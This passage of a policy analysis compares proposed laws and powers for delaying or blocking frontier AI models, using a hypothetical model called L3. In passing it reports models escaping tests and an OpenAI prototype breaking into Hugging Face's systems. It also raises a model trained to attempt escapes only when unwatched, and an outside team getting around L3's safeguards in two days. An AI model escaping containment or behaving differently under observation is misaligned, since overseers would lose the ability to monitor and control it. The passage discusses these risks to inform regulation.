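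Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer must get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other proposals allow a release unless someone stops it. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a model stays unreleased if an overworked regulator never answers. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, in which case its main contribution would be to put unwritten rules into writing.

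The SAFE AI Act would create two powers for different levels of danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors followed the outline with a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues summarise it, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before company staff used them and before release. A model would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

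The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require a developer to keep the growth of its models' abilities within set limits. No other bill goes that far. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies would not have to meet the standards until September 2028.

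In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation in November that overlaps with the SAFE AI Act. The plan includes evaluators inside companies, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is broader than the draft bill from Amodei's company, which mainly covers stopping a release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it claims to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A company that is already ahead could certainly survive a 90-day wait more easily, but the wait would also bind that company most often, because the leader is the first to have a much stronger model.

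| Power | Who can stop a model | Danger required | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | No published level | Developer has to get a licence |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No figure; withdrawal must be necessary and appropriate | Commission has to justify the measure |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department has to persuade the judge |
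| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | The same figures, and "imminent" | Secretary needs adequate evidence |
| MONITOR Act | Government, by withholding approval | None: every advanced model needs approval | Developer has to win approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Developer has to meet the standards |

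Two other proposals differ mainly in who would decide. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In September, Stan reported that the senators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

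None of these proposals is law. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Wrongful blocks, abuse and delay

Supporters of a high bar worry first about mistakes. Dangerous models are presumably much rarer than safe ones, so even a good test will produce many false alarms. Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches both but also wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones. Officials who acted on every alarm would block about 12 models, and 10 of them would be safe. (These figures are invented, like those for Larkfield.)

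The harm from false alarms depends on how long the blocks last. If each block delays a safe model for 45 days, at $50 million a week in lost sales, ten of them cost developers about $3.2 billion. That would be worth paying to stop two $100 billion disasters. If the blocks were permanent, the public would lose ten useful models. The risk of error is therefore a much stronger argument against long orders than against a low bar for short ones. The two stages in the FRONTIER Act reflect this, since the secretary must meet a lower bar to stop a model for 45 days than to stop it for another 90.

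The second worry is that an official could abuse the power to stop a company's main product, for example to punish a chief executive who criticised the president or to help a rival that had donated to a campaign. The temptation is greater when the decision is secret and the standard is vague, and the standard in the June letter, at least, was vague. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, conditions for lifting the order, and notice to Congress within three days. But the secretary would have to publish final orders and not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a provisional order for six weeks. Anthropic's draft offers better protection, because a federal judge has a job for life and doesn't depend on the president's goodwill.

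As described earlier, delay also makes hospitals wait longer for tools that could find flaws in their software, and an American order doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. If the best foreign models are a few months behind, a 90-day order renewed once or twice could use up most of an American developer's lead. An order of a few weeks would not. Even Lorica, who is wary of new regulation and worries about how coordinated slowdowns affect competition, considers short delays to finish safety testing a reasonable compromise.

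### When a high bar comes too late

Strong proof that a model is dangerous may not arrive until an attack happens. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. If the government has to prove that the disaster is more likely than not, it loses, and the model goes on sale with an expected cost of $10 billion. That standard works well when courts are deciding whether something has already happened. To stop a model in time, the government should instead have to prove that a serious risk exists, and a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster is a serious risk. The July text of the FRONTIER Act seems to allow this, if courts accept its loose meaning of "imminent".

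*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of that text on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer would have to report every escape, but that the powers with "actual teeth" apply only to catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of five tests in a month without hurting anyone, officials would receive five reports but might have no clear authority to act. They could argue that the escapes are themselves good evidence of a material risk. That argument would probably succeed if the model could also take over a power company's network, but probably not if it could only send spam.

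The same writer notes that a developer can reduce the number of reported escapes by training the model not to try, or by accidentally training it to try only when nobody is watching. The reports look identical in both cases, so either would reassure an official who can act only on clearly documented harm.

The case for requiring strong evidence before officials can block a model is weakest when a developer wants to publish the model's weights. If officials allow Larkfield to host a model and later find it dangerous, they can order it offline the same day. Published weights are harder to control, because the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. It makes sense to require less proof to block an irreversible release, yet none of the American proposals clearly sets a separate,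 lower standard for open weights. The lack of one matters less under the MONITOR Act, because officials would have to approve the release first.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems was never for sale. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government first and withheld the methods, so internal use gave defenders a head start. But if the same discovery had been made by a careless company, or one whose weights had been stolen, it would have created a danger that no rule about releases could have prevented.

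In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require examinations of models before internal as well as external use. The SAFE AI Act would require these examinations, and the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict internal use in an emergency. The EU's power hardly applies to internal use.

Rules on internal use are harder to write, however. Lorica asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to speed up a training program, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. A fixed wait, as in Amodei's plan, avoids some of this difficulty because officials can count the days, but they still have to decide which models are "much stronger". Lorica is also sceptical of proposals to make companies sell a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for their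 own research, since ordinary customer requests won't reveal what the model does with access to a laboratory's training systems. A wait is useful only if somebody tests the model for that danger during it.

### Who does the testing

Whoever decides whether to delay or block a model will depend on someone else's test results. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, don't need the company's business, but agencies struggle to hire people who understand these models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, and Anthropic's draft would let a company pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence.

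Lorica compares private testers to the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and were paid by the banks selling them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. A verification organisation can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. It must also tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill protects these organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to deter careless testing.

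That threat depends on an office that can carry it out. A second LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the tasks the bill would give the new Under Secretary for AI Security. They include writing the rules for safety frameworks, licensing and supervising the verification organisations, reviewing every incident report and advising on emergency orders. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The under secretary would have no veto over an order, so a Secretary of Commerce could ignore expert advice when deciding whether to stop a model or leave it on sale.

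Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need a verification organisation. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train an equally capable model without one. The secretary could stop that model too, but would have to learn of the danger from someone other than a verification organisation.

### Six questions about one model

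Suppose Larkfield finishes a new model, L3, which takes over a hardened test network in eight of ten attempts when its safeguards are off. The safeguards make it refuse almost every request to carry out an attack, but an outside team got around them in two days. Larkfield has fixed that weakness. The testers need six weeks to check the fix, but Larkfield wants to start selling access in ten days. Its engineers already use L3 to help build L4.

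L3 could clearly do enough damage, since an attack on hospitals could kill more than 50 people. It is less certain whether criminals could get it to help them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a safeguard that failed in two days is probably enough to show a "foreseeable and material risk". Anthropic's draft might be harder to use. If it copies California's definition closely, an attack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and criminals who got around L3's safeguards might supervise it throughout the attack.

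The outcome depends largely on who has to prove what, and how strongly. If Larkfield has to prove that L3 is safe, as under the MONITOR Act, it can't launch in ten days, because nobody can show in that time that L3 has no other weaknesses. If the government has to show adequate evidence of a risk, it will probably win by pointing to the two-day break-in, but it will lose if it has to prove that a disaster is likely.

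Timing causes more trouble. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator's 72 hours begin when the assessment ends, which is more than a month after L3 goes on sale. The Commerce Department could go to the judge earlier, but with only half the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order on the first day of testing. If Larkfield asked for a hearing the next day, the secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38, four days before the testers finish. The secretary would have to either make a full finding without the results or let L3 go on sale before testing ends. A quick appeal helps a developer that has done nothing wrong, but here it would force a decision on worse evidence. Congress could fix this by letting the secretary extend a provisional order once, for a few weeks, while a named test is under way.

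The European Commission could ask Larkfield to delay L3's launch in Europe, but the Commission would first have to consider stronger safeguards. L3 could still go on sale in the United States. If officials used export controls again, they could act within a day, and Larkfield would not know what it had to prove or when the restriction would end.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act also lets the secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels, whereas the analysis above assumes that officials must either block L3 or allow its release. The secretary could let Larkfield sell L3, with close monitoring, to software companies, banks and hospital suppliers that it has checked, and forbid general access and publication of the weights until the testers finish. Engineers could keep using L3 on L4 inside an isolated network. If the approved customers brought in 40% of the expected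 sales, a 45-day order would cost Larkfield about $190 million instead of $320 million, and defenders would get six weeks to repair their software before anyone else could use the model to find the same flaws. Larkfield would have little reason to complain about that order, but it would have good reason if the secretary renewed the restriction after the testers found nothing.
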